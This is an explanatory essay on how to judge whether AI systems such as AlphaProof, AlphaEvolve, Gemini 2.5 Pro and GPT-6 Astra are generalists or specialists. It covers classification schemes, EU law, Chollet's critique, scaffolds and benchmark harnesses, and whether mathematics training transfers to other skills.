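AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is at the top of the scale for performance and at the bottom of the scale for breadth. On a single scale from weak to strong AI, a reader would have to place it above or below ChatGPT, and either ranking would be misleading.

A general system's level is the one it reaches on most tasks, so one brilliant result hardly changes it. In 2023, Morris and colleagues judged that chatbots were competent at short essays but still at the lowest level in mathematics. The judgment about mathematics is long out of date, since developers have now reported perfect IMO scores for several language models. But on this scheme, those scores change the rating for only one kind of task. A medal can show how well a system performs in mathematics, but readers need its results on other kinds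 of task to judge whether it is a generalist.

The scheme's weak point is that it doesn't define which tasks "everything else" includes. Morris and colleagues leave open which tasks should count and what proportion a system must master, though they expect the proportion to be very high but below 100%, because individual people's abilities are uneven too. They propose no benchmark, but recommend that a future one keep adding new tasks. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which assesses competing definitions of AGI, praises the scheme for treating generality explicitly but finds that the link between percentiles and levels needs more work. It also notes that no fixed procedure governs changes to the levels or the choice of benchmarks, and that both remain tied to the laboratory that wrote the scheme. The laboratory's follow-up, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026),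 still finds that existing tests don't cover the full breadth of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with people.

### Five degrees instead of two classes

Levels of AGI has five grades of performance above "no AI" but only two of generality, narrow and general. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, argue that generality comes in degrees as well, and that anyone forecasting a system's impact needs to know how narrow or general it is. Apart from a zero for systems that can't do anything, they distinguish five:

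- **G.1:** The system masters one task, such as a single game, and can't transfer its skill even to closely related ones. AlphaGo is their example.
- **G.2:** It masters a closely related set of tasks that share a structure and a type of objective. They put Waymo's self-driving car here.
- **G.3:** It works successfully in several domains that call on different abilities, such as language and logic. ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, both belong here.
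- **G.4:** It works successfully in the majority of human cognitive domains.
- **G.5:** It can do the entire range of human cognitive tasks.

The extra degrees of generality are useful at the lower end, where they separate AlphaGo, which plays one game, from AlphaZero, whose method covers three. A single "narrow" category would hide that difference. Higher up, the degrees are too coarse. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools above ChatGPT-3.5 on each of the three other properties they grade, including autonomy, but give both the same degree of generality. Gato, which captions photographs and controls a robot arm, could arguably be rated G.3 as well, despite its poor conversation, because the scheme sets no numerical threshold for "successfully". The performance scale of Morris and colleagues provides one, so the two schemes work better together.

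### Generality in European law

The European Union's AI Act places special duties on providers of general-purpose models, so it needs a definition that courts can use. The definition, quoted in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026), requires "significant generality" and the ability to perform "a wide range of distinct tasks" competently. It mentions training on large amounts of data only as an example of how such a model might come about. The Act thus uses the breadth criterion but, like Levels of AGI, doesn't specify how many tasks are enough.

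The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 use a proxy for breadth. They treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) and it can generate language, or images or video from text. This is only a rule of thumb, and the Commission gives examples of models that exceed the computing threshold but don't count, such as those that only transcribe speech, play games or simulate the weather.

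AlphaProof shows why the exceptions are necessary. Even if Google's chips ran at a tenth of their advertised top speed, the 80,000 TPU-days of its main training phase would come to about 6 × 10²³ operations, six times the threshold. AlphaProof also writes text, but only in Lean, and it is debatable whether Lean is language in the Commission's sense. The sensible way to decide is to look at what else the model can do, although the threshold was meant to make that unnecessary.

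Wang and colleagues are skeptical of thresholds based on computing and model size. Regulators like these measures because they are easy to define and apply, but they are often poor proxies for the harms that different uses of a model could cause. Wang and colleagues instead define general-purpose AI by how developers trained the model. The developers must have used self-supervision, in which a network learns to predict missing parts of its training data, and must not have also trained it for a specific task. A model that meets this condition remains general-purpose even if someone later fine-tunes it for a single prediction task.

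Read literally, that wording could include AlphaProof's network, which was first trained to predict code and mathematical text. Wang and colleagues surely don't intend this, and they note that some self-supervised systems serve specific purposes. But the example supports judging systems by performance, because a network can start with broad training and end up able to do one thing, and only testing what it can do now will reveal that.

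### How many tasks does AlphaProof do?

Everything so far assumes that tasks can be counted. AlphaProof does one task if the task is proving or disproving statements in Lean. It does three if its branches of olympiad mathematics (algebra, number theory and combinatorics) count separately, and about 80 million if each statement in its training set is a task. The last count has some basis, since Hubert and colleagues define each statement as a distinct reinforcement learning problem.

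The criterion also requires a system to do its tasks well, so the count depends on the pass mark as well as on how the tasks are divided. Suppose AlphaProof passes a task if it solves at least half of the problems. If mathematics is divided by branch, AlphaProof with its largest computing budget passes two tasks out of three, because it solved more than 70% of past olympiad problems in number theory and algebra but 20.3% in combinatorics. If mathematics is divided by contest, it passes all three, with 99.6% of a set of high-school competition problems, 58.3% of the IMO problems and 56.1% of the Putnam problems solved. Raising the pass mark to 60% leaves the count by branch at two but lowers the count by contest to one.

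Hubert and colleagues call AlphaProof's main network a "generalist" and its further-trained copies "specialists". These labels also depend on the range of tasks considered. The distinction works well among Lean statements, but both are specialists when compared across all the things people do at work. Even a specialist copy can cover more than one target problem. For their benchmark tests, the researchers pooled the variants of different target problems so that one training run could serve them all.

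*A case for specialisation in non-human entities* (El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Tighanimine, 2025) gives the example of a language model that translates messages on a social media platform. Its use could be described as "social media", "translation" or "next-token prediction", and the more precise the description, the less general the model appears. The loosest description makes generality too easy to achieve, since components such as encryption algorithms serve an even greater variety of products. Under the most precise one, a chatbot has a single task, predicting the next token, and is as narrow as a chess program.

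El-Mhamdi and colleagues lean towards counting the tasks that outside users can ask a system to perform, such as the separate functions it offers programmers. An advantage of this count is that it ignores internal steps, so a large firm with an accounting department and a sales team still counts as specialized if it sells one product. But a chatbot may offer programmers just one function, which takes in text and returns text. El-Mhamdi and colleagues admit that some functions are more general than others, which brings back the original problem. They also discuss weighting by money. They report that, according to a leaked document, OpenAI and Microsoft privately treated a system as general if it brought in hundreds of billions of dollars. By such a standard, they note, BlackRock's trading system Aladdin would probably be more general than any language model.

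Levels of AGI has the same problem. Its table places leading language models in the general column at the lowest level, and also in the narrow column, one level up, "for a subset of tasks" such as short essays. Morris and colleagues have good reasons for both entries, but together they make the same model narrow or general depending on which of its tasks one considers.

The criterion is still useful, but anyone comparing two systems has to describe both at the same level of detail. It would be unfair to count AlphaProof's 80 million statements as separate tasks while counting everything a chatbot does as one task, or the reverse. If each input counts as a task, even a pocket calculator can do 10¹⁶ tasks just by adding pairs of whole numbers below 100 million. Nobody calls it a generalist, because a person who has watched it do a hundred of these sums can be confident about the rest. This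 suggests a rough rule that two tasks should count separately if success at one leaves real doubt about success at the other. By this rule, AlphaProof's branches of mathematics are separate tasks to some extent, given its 20.3% in combinatorics, but its individual statements mostly aren't.

Readers also don't need to count abilities when one system can do everything another can and more. If a chatbot can write Lean proofs as well as AlphaProof can, and also translate letters, it is the broader system however finely the tasks are described. In practice, one system rarely matches another on everything, but the gaps in breadth that matter for reading milestones are wide enough to see without a precise count.

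Where the gap is small, the classification depends on the reference set of tasks, which somebody has to choose. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) argues that the case for or against caring about generality depends on assumptions about which practical outcomes are desirable. The choice of tasks depends on such assumptions too. A hospital and a games studio would draw up different lists, and neither would be wrong. It is therefore safest to state the range when using the word "generalist", as in "a generalist among the subjects of the IMO".

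### Skill that developers have bought

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, raised a deeper objection before today's language models existed. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argues that developers can give a system almost any level of skill at a task through priors (knowledge they build into the system) or training data. With enough of either, the system can excel at the task without being able to cope with anything new.

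Adding more tasks doesn't make a benchmark a better test of generality if the developers know the tasks in advance, because they can prepare the system for each one. Chollet made this complaint about the multi-task benchmarks of the time, including a suite of video games and a well-known set of language tests. Gato, which came three years later, is a good example, since it needed further training for tasks beyond its original 604. Those 604 tasks are impressive by the breadth criterion, but Chollet would see them as hundreds of separate skills, each gained by preparing for a known task.

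He distinguishes system-centric generalization, the ability to handle situations new to the system, from developer-aware generalization, the ability to handle situations new to both the system and its developers. Suppose an engineer studies 1,000 photographs of cats and dogs and writes fixed rules for telling them apart. The photographs are new to the program, but they aren't a fair test because the engineer used them to write the rules. Testing whether the rules generalize requires photographs the engineer hasn't studied.

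Chollet also grades generalization by how unfamiliar the new situation is:

1. A program that plays tic-tac-toe by working through every possible position doesn't generalize at all, since nothing can surprise it.
2. Local generalization covers new cases of a known task, such as another photograph of a cat.
3. Broad generalization covers situations that the developers couldn't foresee, across a category of related tasks. A household robot that could make coffee in a stranger's kitchen would have it.
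4. Extreme generalization covers entirely new tasks that have only abstract features in common with earlier ones. In 2019, he thought only humans and possibly other intelligent species were capable of it.

An olympiad medal ranks lower on this scale than it first appears to, because everyone knows long beforehand what sort of problems the contest will set, even though the problems themselves are new to the system and its developers. Solving them is more like classifying new cat photographs than working in a strange kitchen. A good olympiad problem arguably needs an idea that contestants haven't practiced, so the medal probably shows something more than local generalization, but it doesn't show that the system could take up an unfamiliar kind of work.

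Chollet instead wants to measure how efficiently a system acquires skill. His measure covers a range of tasks and controls for the system's priors, its experience, and the difficulty of generalizing from that experience to the test. If two systems reach the same skill at the same tasks, the one that started with less knowledge and needed less practice is more intelligent. By this measure, a teenager who scores 28 at the IMO is far ahead of AlphaProof, which trained on more problems than anyone could read in a lifetime. Reasoning models have also had far more practice than any human, because they first train on a large part of the internet. To apply his idea, Chollet created ARC, a set of puzzles that assume only the kind of knowledge people have at birth or soon after. Its latest version is ARC-AGI-3.

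The AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who helped popularize the term AGI, applied a similar objection to chatbots. *Generative AI vs. AGI* (Goertzel, 2023) describes them as narrow systems that don't look narrow, because their scope is so broad compared with any one person's mind. He prefers to call them "closed-scope". They can do many of the tasks that have examples on the internet, but people keep inventing tasks that nobody has done before. His claim that their scope is tied to existing human knowledge looks too strong now that an OpenAI model has disproved a long-standing belief in geometry. But the internet is full of mathematical proofs, so this was a new result from a familiar kind of task, and his broader point still holds.

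A defender of the breadth criterion can accept nearly all of this and reply that it concerns a different question. Chollet himself says that performance on a task is a "perfectly appropriate" measure when handling that task, as specified, is the whole purpose of the system. To someone who needs a contract translated, a skill learned from a trillion words of text is as useful as the same skill learned in an afternoon. A forecaster who wants to know which jobs a model could affect this year also needs a list of what it can do, however much training that took.

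The reply is convincing for users, but less so for forecasters who look further ahead. If a laboratory paid for each of a model's skills separately, it will have to pay for the next one too, so a long list of present skills is a poor reason to expect more for free. The breadth criterion can meet part of this objection if outsiders choose the tasks and keep inventing new ones. Morris and colleagues ask for this and, citing Chollet, count learning new skills among the abilities that a general system must have. A test that follows their advice would give developers much less chance to prepare, without anyone having to inspect the system.

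### How the three systems fare

AlphaProof is a specialist by this criterion, provided its tasks are described at a level of detail that would also make sense for a chatbot. It belongs in the narrow column of Morris and colleagues' scheme, at a high level of performance. On Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale, it is G.1 if proving Lean statements counts as one task and G.2 if the branches of mathematics count separately.

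AlphaEvolve is harder to classify. Its milestones cover a wide range of subjects, from matrix multiplication to the scheduling of Google's computers, but the task always has the same form, in which AlphaEvolve receives a program and tries to raise its score. This fits the wording of G.2, a shared structure and type of objective, rather well. AlphaEvolve could improve a letter of complaint only if somebody first wrote a program to grade letters. It is a generalist if we count only problems that a machine can score, but a specialist if we count all the problems people have. Most of the published evidence comes from mathematics and computing, where machine scoring is easiest.

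Reasoning models that the public can use are generalists by this criterion, and it's the one they pass most easily. They reach at least G.3, which can be confirmed without knowing anything about their training. The classification is less certain for the models that won gold at the 2025 IMO, because there is little published evidence of what those exact versions can do outside mathematics and programming. They could probably do much else, but the test's great advantage is that anyone can run it, and only the makers of these models and a few invited mathematicians have used them.

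## What is being classed: the model, the whole system or the method

The model, the whole system and the method can differ in breadth, so two people who disagree about whether a milestone came from a generalist may be classing different things. The criteria of shared weights and no aimed training apply to the model, meaning the trained network. The criteria about translators and hand-built engines apply to the whole system that produced the result, including its scaffold and any human help. People who call AlphaZero general usually mean the method, since DeepMind trained a separate network for each game.

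AlphaEvolve is a good test case because Google has given it opposite labels. Google DeepMind calls the system "general-purpose" in its white paper. Google Cloud's *Overview of AlphaEvolve*, written for customers, calls it "a specialized AI coding agent" and warns that it is "not a general-purpose developer assistant".

The labels conflict partly because the two documents compare AlphaEvolve with different systems. The white paper compares it with AlphaTensor, an earlier DeepMind system that only looked for ways to multiply matrices. Google Cloud compares it with coding assistants, which can write a program from a description in English. AlphaEvolve is broader than AlphaTensor, but it is narrower than a coding assistant because it needs a complete, working program before it can start. The labels also cover different parts of AlphaEvolve.

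### How AlphaEvolve works

Before a run, a person writes an evaluator and a starting program, and marks the parts of the program that AlphaEvolve may change. The starting program can be very crude, as long as it runs. The person can also add background, such as equations or research papers. A program called the controller then repeats these steps:

1. It picks one earlier program from a database to improve, and a few others as inspiration.
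2. It puts them into a prompt, together with their scores, some instructions and the user's background material.
3. A Gemini model proposes edits, each consisting of a passage to find and a passage to replace it with. In the original experiments, Gemini 2.0 Flash made many quick proposals, and the slower Gemini 2.0 Pro made occasional better ones.
4. The evaluator runs the edited program and scores it. It can begin with easy tests and drop programs that do badly on them.
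5. Promising programs go back into the database with their scores. The database favors high scorers but also keeps some variety, so that the search doesn't settle on one idea too early.

Google DeepMind mentions the search for large graphs as a simple use. A graph here is a set of points, some of which are linked in pairs. Suppose a mathematician wants the largest graph in which every group of three points contains at least one linked pair and at least one unlinked pair. The evaluator could be this short:

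```python
from itertools import combinations

def evaluate():
    points, links = build_graph()    # AlphaEvolve rewrites build_graph
    for group in combinations(points, 3):
        linked = sum({a, b} in links for a, b in combinations(group, 2))
        if linked in (0, 3):
            return {"size": 0}
    return {"size": len(points)}
```

The starting program might return three points in a chain, which scores 3. Gemini might propose five points that are all linked to each other. Every group of three then has three linked pairs, so this scores 0. Another proposal adds a fourth point to the chain and closes it into a ring, which scores 4, and a later prompt includes that program. Someone reading the program might well think of a ring of five, which would score 5 if Gemini proposed it. No higher score is possible, because mathematicians have proved that no graph with six points has the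 property.

The evaluator only checks graphs and contains nothing about how to build them, so it isn't a hand-built engine. It is also easy to adapt, since changing two numbers turns the question into one about groups of five points, a famously hard problem.

The person setting up the run also decides what should evolve. For many of its mathematical problems, Google DeepMind evolved search procedures instead of programs that build the answer directly. Each procedure received the best answer so far and a fixed amount of time, such as 1,000 seconds, to improve on it. Procedures from early in a run tended to make large gains from a poor start, while later ones made small adjustments to good answers.

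### What it has found

AlphaEvolve was tested on some 50 mathematical problems in analysis, combinatorics, geometry, number theory and other branches. It matched the best known results on about 75% of them and improved on those results in about 20%, starting each search from a simple or random construction. Some of the improvements are small. In 11 dimensions, AlphaEvolve found a way for 593 equal spheres to touch a central one, and the previous record was 592. On a problem posed by Paul Erdős, it improved a bound of about 0.38 in the sixth decimal place. The mathematicians Javier Gómez-Serrano and Terence Tao suggested most of the problems on which it made discoveries and advised on how to formulate them.

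AlphaEvolve also improved the best known methods for multiplying matrices of 14 different sizes. The schoolbook way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices takes 64 multiplications, and Volker Strassen's 1969 method takes 49. AlphaEvolve reduced this to 48 for matrices of complex numbers. It rewrote a standard program that searches for such methods, and the improved program found the new one. For some other sizes, the researchers got better results by putting their own ideas into the starting program.

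Google has also used AlphaEvolve on four engineering problems:

| What AlphaEvolve changed | What the evaluator measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The rule for assigning jobs to machines in data centers | performance in a simulator | recovers 0.7% of Google's computing resources on average |
| Matrix multiplication code for training Gemini | running time on Google's chips | 23% faster on average, cutting Gemini's training time by 1% |
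| An arithmetic circuit in a Google chip | area and power use | removed unnecessary bits, which later design tools also caught |
| Code for attention, a core step in language models | running time | core step 32% faster, surrounding code 15% faster |

AlphaEvolve produced a formula for Google's data centers that is a few lines long and compares the processing power and memory a job needs with what a machine has free. The data centers now run this formula without a language model, and it can only rank machines. A program that AlphaEvolve produces can therefore be far narrower than AlphaEvolve itself.

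All of these problems have solutions that a computer can score. Google DeepMind acknowledges this as a limitation, because it rules out tasks that need experiments by hand. An LLM can grade some qualities that are hard to score with code, such as simplicity, but only as a supplement to the evaluator. Google Cloud also advises against using AlphaEvolve where existing methods give exact solutions, as in linear programming.

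### What each part contributes

To find out which parts of AlphaEvolve mattered, Google DeepMind removed them one at a time and ran each reduced version three times. On matrix multiplication, it tried five reduced versions:

- The model received the same starting program every time, so nothing evolved.
- The prompt contained no background on the problem.
- The model could not add its own suggestions to the prompt.
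- Only one function in the program could change.
- A single small model made all the proposals.

Google DeepMind also tried the first two on the sphere problem. The full version did better in every case, and Google DeepMind describes each part's contribution as significant. Neither Gemini nor the loop around it explains the results on its own. FunSearch, AlphaEvolve's predecessor, had a similar loop but used small models trained only on code. It needed millions of model outputs, while AlphaEvolve needs thousands, and larger models didn't help it.

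Other researchers doubt that the details of the loop matter much. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) compares such systems with simpler alternatives. On mathematical bounds, simple and complex methods did about equally well when they searched the same range of possible programs. Widening that range helped all of them, and domain knowledge in the prompt strongly affected how quickly they found good solutions. These results are hard to reconcile with the gains that Google DeepMind attributes to evolution, though the experiments weren't the same. If they hold up, some of the credit given to the loop for AlphaEvolve's results belongs to the people who set up each problem.

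Their choices can also hurt the results. In *Let the Barbarians In* (2025), a study of similar systems on computer-performance problems, evolution stalled on a data-reordering task because the starting program didn't reorder columns at all. On a scheduling task, a simple starting program led to better results than a stronger one, which had restricted the search. The researchers recommend three to five varied starting programs. They also found that hints speed up the search but can make it less exploratory.

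### Three answers for AlphaEvolve

If we class by the model, AlphaEvolve's milestones belong to a generalist, because Gemini 2.0 also translates and answers questions, and nobody retrained it for matrices. But this criterion credits Gemini with results its users couldn't get just by asking for them. AlphaEvolve did worse without its evolutionary step, even with a large computing budget.

Classing a system by its configured run seems too strict. By that criterion, AlphaEvolve's milestones belong to a specialist, because a run with an evaluator for matrix multiplication will never produce a scheduling rule, however long it continues. But a chatbot answering a tax question is also doing only one thing. The two systems differ in how much work it takes to switch tasks. The chatbot's user types another sentence, while AlphaEvolve's user writes another evaluator, which can take anywhere from hours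 to months.

If the method is what is being classed, AlphaEvolve covers any problem whose solution can be written as an algorithm and checked automatically, as Google DeepMind claims in its announcement. The claim is plausible, but AlphaZero's method is general in a similar sense. One can infer little about a system from its method's range without also knowing how many resources it takes to apply the method again.

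It seems best to class whatever stays the same from one task to the next, and to count whatever changes as work that each new task requires. Google has more or less made this division itself for AlphaEvolve. Google Cloud's *Logical flow and architecture of the Cloud AlphaEvolve agent* explains that the service provides the models, the program database, the software that writes the prompts and the logic that connects them, while customers must build the evaluator. The part that Google supplies is a generalist among problems that a computer can score, but each new problem needs an evaluator and a starting program.

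AlphaProof is a specialist by the same rule, because the parts that don't change between theorems work only in Lean.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro and the 2025 olympiad

The same reasoning model can get very different scores with different scaffolds. Readers can easily miss this because the scaffold is often so simple that reports don't mention it. On the 2025 IMO problems, Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged about 13 points out of 42 in one test and solved five of the six problems in another.

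The 13 points come from MathArena, a project that tests models on new contests soon after they are held. *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) explains that each model answers every problem four times and that two human judges grade each proof independently. Even this test used a scaffold. According to Epoch AI, the model chose each of its four answers from 32 drafts by judging them in a knockout tournament. MathArena's team said informally that this improved the results significantly.

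The higher result comes from Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*. They turned off web search, code and all other tools, and used one model in every role:

1. The model writes a solution, with instructions to value rigor over reaching an answer.
2. It reviews and improves its draft. Gemini could use at most 32,768 tokens of reasoning per request and nearly always used them all on the first draft, so this step gives it a second allowance.
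3. With a new prompt that tells it to act as an olympiad grader, the model lists errors and gaps without fixing them.
4. Optionally, it goes through the list and removes false alarms.
5. It revises the solution, which then goes back to step 3.
6. The pipeline accepts a solution if it passes the check five times, and rejects it if serious errors keep appearing.

The pipeline failed only on problem 6, which the gold-medal models from OpenAI and Google also failed to solve. Huang and Yang put its accuracy at about 85.7%, but five problems out of six is 83.3%. They later also solved five problems with each of two other models, xAI's Grok 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5. GPT-5 came out after the contest, so it may have seen the problems in training.

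In the first version of the work, two of Gemini's five solutions relied on hints. The prompt for problem 1 suggested mathematical induction, and the prompt for problem 2 suggested analytic geometry. Huang and Yang then removed the hints, changed nothing else and still got both solutions, though with more computing. They conclude that the hints only saved effort. That is fair for the final result, but choosing an approach is part of solving an olympiad problem, so the first version showed three unaided solutions.

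The comparison with 13 points also isn't quite fair. MathArena fixed the number of attempts, while Huang and Yang ran their pipeline "some number of times" to get a correct solution. In August 2025, Epoch AI noted that nobody had independently verified the result and that it wasn't preregistered. Huang and Yang have published all the proofs, so mathematicians can check them, but the proofs don't show how many runs failed first.

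Later tests by others suggest that the pipeline helps, but by varying amounts. MathArena ran the public code with Gemini 2.5 Pro on the 2025 International Mathematics Competition, a contest for university students held after the code came out. Huang and Yang report that the score rose from 57.7% to 94.5%, which would have moved Gemini from 92nd place to third among 434 human contestants.

The gains were smaller on a set of proof problems in *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), where human experts graded the answers. The paper's team includes developers of Google's gold-medal Gemini. The last three rows show results on parts of the advanced set, including problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO).

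| Problems | Gemini 2.5 Pro alone | With Huang and Yang's pipeline | Gold-medal Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic set | 55.2% | 69.5% | 89.0% |
| Advanced set | 17.6% | 24.8% | 65.7% |
| Advanced: novel problems | 15.9% | 17.5% | 61.1% |
| Advanced: IMO 2024 | 7.1% | 19.1% | 76.2% |
| Advanced: USAMO 2025 | 33.3% | 52.4% | 69.0% |

On the novel problems, the pipeline added less than two percentage points, possibly because some of the older contest problems were in Gemini's training data and the pipeline helped it use what it had memorized. But that can't explain the success at the 2025 IMO, because Gemini 2.5 Pro came out before the contest. The novel problems may have been harder, or the testers may have allowed fewer attempts.

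At the 2025 IMO, the public Gemini was 22 points behind the gold-medal version, and Huang and Yang's scaffold closed that gap. On the advanced problems in the table, however, the gold-medal version is still 41 percentage points ahead of the public model with the pipeline. This is strong evidence that the models themselves differed in ability, not only their scaffolds. The IMO result shows that a good scaffold was enough for five fairly accessible problems, not that Google's further work on the model was unnecessary.

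### GPT-6 Astra and two harnesses

The effect of a scaffold was even easier to see in September 2026, when ARC Prize, the organization behind François Chollet's ARC puzzles, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3. This version consists of small games on a grid of 64 × 64 colored cells. The player gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal. Scores depend on how many actions the player needs compared with humans. When the benchmark came out in March 2026, humans could solve every game and leading AI systems scored below 1%, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

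ARC Prize ran Astra in two harnesses. In the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write down. The Provider Adapter uses features that OpenAI built for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations, which OpenAI calls compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores:

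| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The best score in the Standard harness was 62.7% and cost about $26,000, while the best with the Provider Adapter was 99.9% and cost about $19,000. Astra scored much higher with the adapter at reasoning effort "none" than in the Standard harness at maximum effort. Reasoning effort also changes the Standard scores a great deal but hardly affects the adapter scores. The Standard harness may therefore measure how well a model takes notes as much as how well it learns a game.

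OpenAI had complained about this in July, when its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders explain in OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the official harness threw away the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. Sol had to work out each game afresh at every move, with only a record of its actions and brief notes. With retained reasoning and compaction, its score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI uses both settings in ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex, and trains its models to work that way.

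The argument for the Standard harness is that it treats all companies alike. ARC Prize also believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. Both positions are reasonable because they concern different things. The Standard harness is better for comparing models, since each runs in the same scaffold, while the Provider Adapter is a better guide to what customers get when they use a model with its usual memory.

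Comparisons between models can mislead when they mix scores from different harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how a comparison between Astra's 99.9% and Sol's 7.8% spread widely, including in TNW's own coverage. Astra's score came from the Provider Adapter and Sol's from the Standard harness. With the Standard harness alone, the score rose from 7.8% for Sol to 62.7% for Astra, which is still a very large gain.

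### General and fitted scaffolds

A scaffold should disqualify a system as a generalist only if someone fitted it to the task. Even a chatbot has software that stores the conversation and passes it to the model, so excluding every system with a scaffold would leave no generalists.

According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet has proposed a rule for ARC-AGI-3 that excludes harnesses that are "custom-made to solve the benchmark" or contain knowledge of its format. The rule allows general settings that nobody developed for the benchmark and that every customer can use. Retained reasoning and compaction pass because OpenAI built them for long conversations of any kind. The selection procedure that OpenAI wrote for o1-ioi would fail an equivalent rule for programming contests because the team had tuned it on earlier contests.

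Huang and Yang's pipeline has both general and specialized parts. Drafting, criticizing and revising would suit a legal brief as well as a proof. The prompts are narrower, since they define what counts as a gap in a proof and tell the model to grade like an olympiad examiner. The original hints were narrower still, because each applied to a single problem. "Model-agnostic" in the paper's title means only that the pipeline works with several models, not that it works in several fields.

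Chollet's rule depends on why people built a scaffold, which outsiders can't always find out. A company could also try a hundred general settings and report the one that happened to suit the benchmark. Running the unchanged scaffold on other tasks would help with both problems. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent systems, recommends checking whether a harness's gains carry over to other tasks and other models. Huang and Yang's pipeline has passed such a test with three models and a university mathematics contest, though its gain on novel problems was small. A test on legal briefs would better show how general the pipeline is.

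The survey also suggests building harnesses in layers, with a general base and an adapter for each field. It lists memory and result checking among the parts that designers most often have to fit to the task. This is true of AlphaEvolve's evaluator, but the memory features that helped Astra so much are the same in all of OpenAI's products. A reader therefore has to look at the particular scaffold rather than the type of component.

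The model itself can also adapt the system to a task. In another experiment, ARC Prize gave Astra a place to run its own code. For a maze game with guards, Astra wrote a program to find routes, then added one for combat and another to predict the guards' patrols. These tools were as specialized as any a human engineer might have written for the game. ARC Prize treats the results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, and doesn't compare them with those of its human testers, who had no such help. But the tools count in favor of classing Astra as a generalist, because it would presumably write different ones for the next game.

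People still write the evaluator for AlphaEvolve. An evaluator always contains knowledge of the task, so Chollet's rule would exclude it from a benchmark. The rule makes sense there, because a benchmark is meant to test what a system can do without special preparation. A discovery, such as a faster way to multiply matrices, is just as real and useful when the system needed preparation. But the next discovery will need preparation too, so a reader should ask how much.

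## Whether the class of a system predicts progress on other tasks

Labeling a system a generalist or a specialist is useful to readers only if a generalist's milestone predicts gains in other fields better than a specialist's does.

When a network does only one task, we can safely predict that progress on it won't carry over to others. AlphaProof's network writes only Lean tactics, so further training on proofs can't make it better at medical questions. In a network that does several tasks, gains on one can spread to others, and researchers can study how far by training a language model on one subject and testing it on others.

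### Training on mathematics alone

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) used different methods to train copies of one model on the same mathematics problems. The model was Qwen3-14B-Base, an openly available network from Alibaba with 14 billion weights.

Two copies learned by supervised fine-tuning, imitating solutions from a larger model, Qwen3-32B, after the researchers discarded those with wrong final answers. One copy imitated long chains of thought, and the other imitated what Qwen3-32B writes with its thinking mode switched off. Another copy learned by RL, with a reward for each right final answer, so it was not trained on the larger model's reasoning.

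The researchers then tested every version on four benchmarks in each of three groups. The "other reasoning" group covers science, programming, planning and medical questions. The "non-reasoning" group covers conversation, common sense, following instructions and factual accuracy.

| Version | Mathematics | Other reasoning | Non-reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 27.7% | 30.2% | 45.7% |
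| Imitating long reasoning | 49.8% | 45.3% | 21.1% |
| Imitating answers without thinking | 32.2% | 44.1% | 29.0% |
| RL | 53.8% | 51.0% | 53.2% |

These are averages of the individual scores. (For the RL version's average on other reasoning tasks, the paper gives 60.0%, which doesn't match its four scores.) RL on mathematics raised the average in all three groups. Imitating long reasoning raised the mathematics average almost as much, but the non-reasoning average fell by more than half.

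The averages combine very different gains on individual tests. With RL, accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 13.0% to 55.7%. Accuracy on programming rose from 29.7% to 40.6%. Despite the large gain in mathematics, accuracy on the medical questions rose only 2.6 percentage points, from 37.6% to 40.2%.

The planning test probably makes the spread look larger than it was. All three trained versions jumped from 10.7% to between 65% and 70%, including the one that barely improved at mathematics. The original model may have failed to answer in the form the test required, a problem that almost any further training would fix. Without the planning test, the RL version's gain in other reasoning falls from about 21 points to 9.5, and the gain from imitating long reasoning almost disappears.

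Huan and colleagues also define a transferability index. For each test, they divide the gain by the starting score. They then average these relative gains within each group and compare the groups:

index = (average relative gain in the other group ÷ average relative gain in mathematics) × 100

The RL version's relative gains on the non-reasoning tests are 182%, 9%, 1% and 14%, an average of about 52%. Its average gain in mathematics is 176%, so the index is about 29. But most of that comes from one conversation test on which the model started at 10%, and without it the index would be about 5.

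The evidence that imitation does damage looks stronger. The original model already followed instructions well, scoring 69.2%. It scored 70.0% after RL, but only 42.3% after imitating long reasoning. The same pattern appeared among more than 20 public reasoning models, where those trained with RL consistently transferred better. Those models differ in many other ways, so the controlled experiment is stronger evidence.

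One explanation is that RL trains the model on text it wrote itself and so mostly strengthens habits it already has, whereas imitation pulls it towards another model's way of writing. The measurements partly support this. After RL, the model's choice of words stayed closer to the original's, and on mathematics problems the words that changed most included connectives such as "But" and "So". However, on the non-reasoning tests, the network's internal activity shifted by an average of 36.9 after RL and 38.2 after imitating long reasoning, although the accuracies were 53.2% and 21.1%. The size of the shift therefore doesn't explain why only the model trained by imitation lost its skills.

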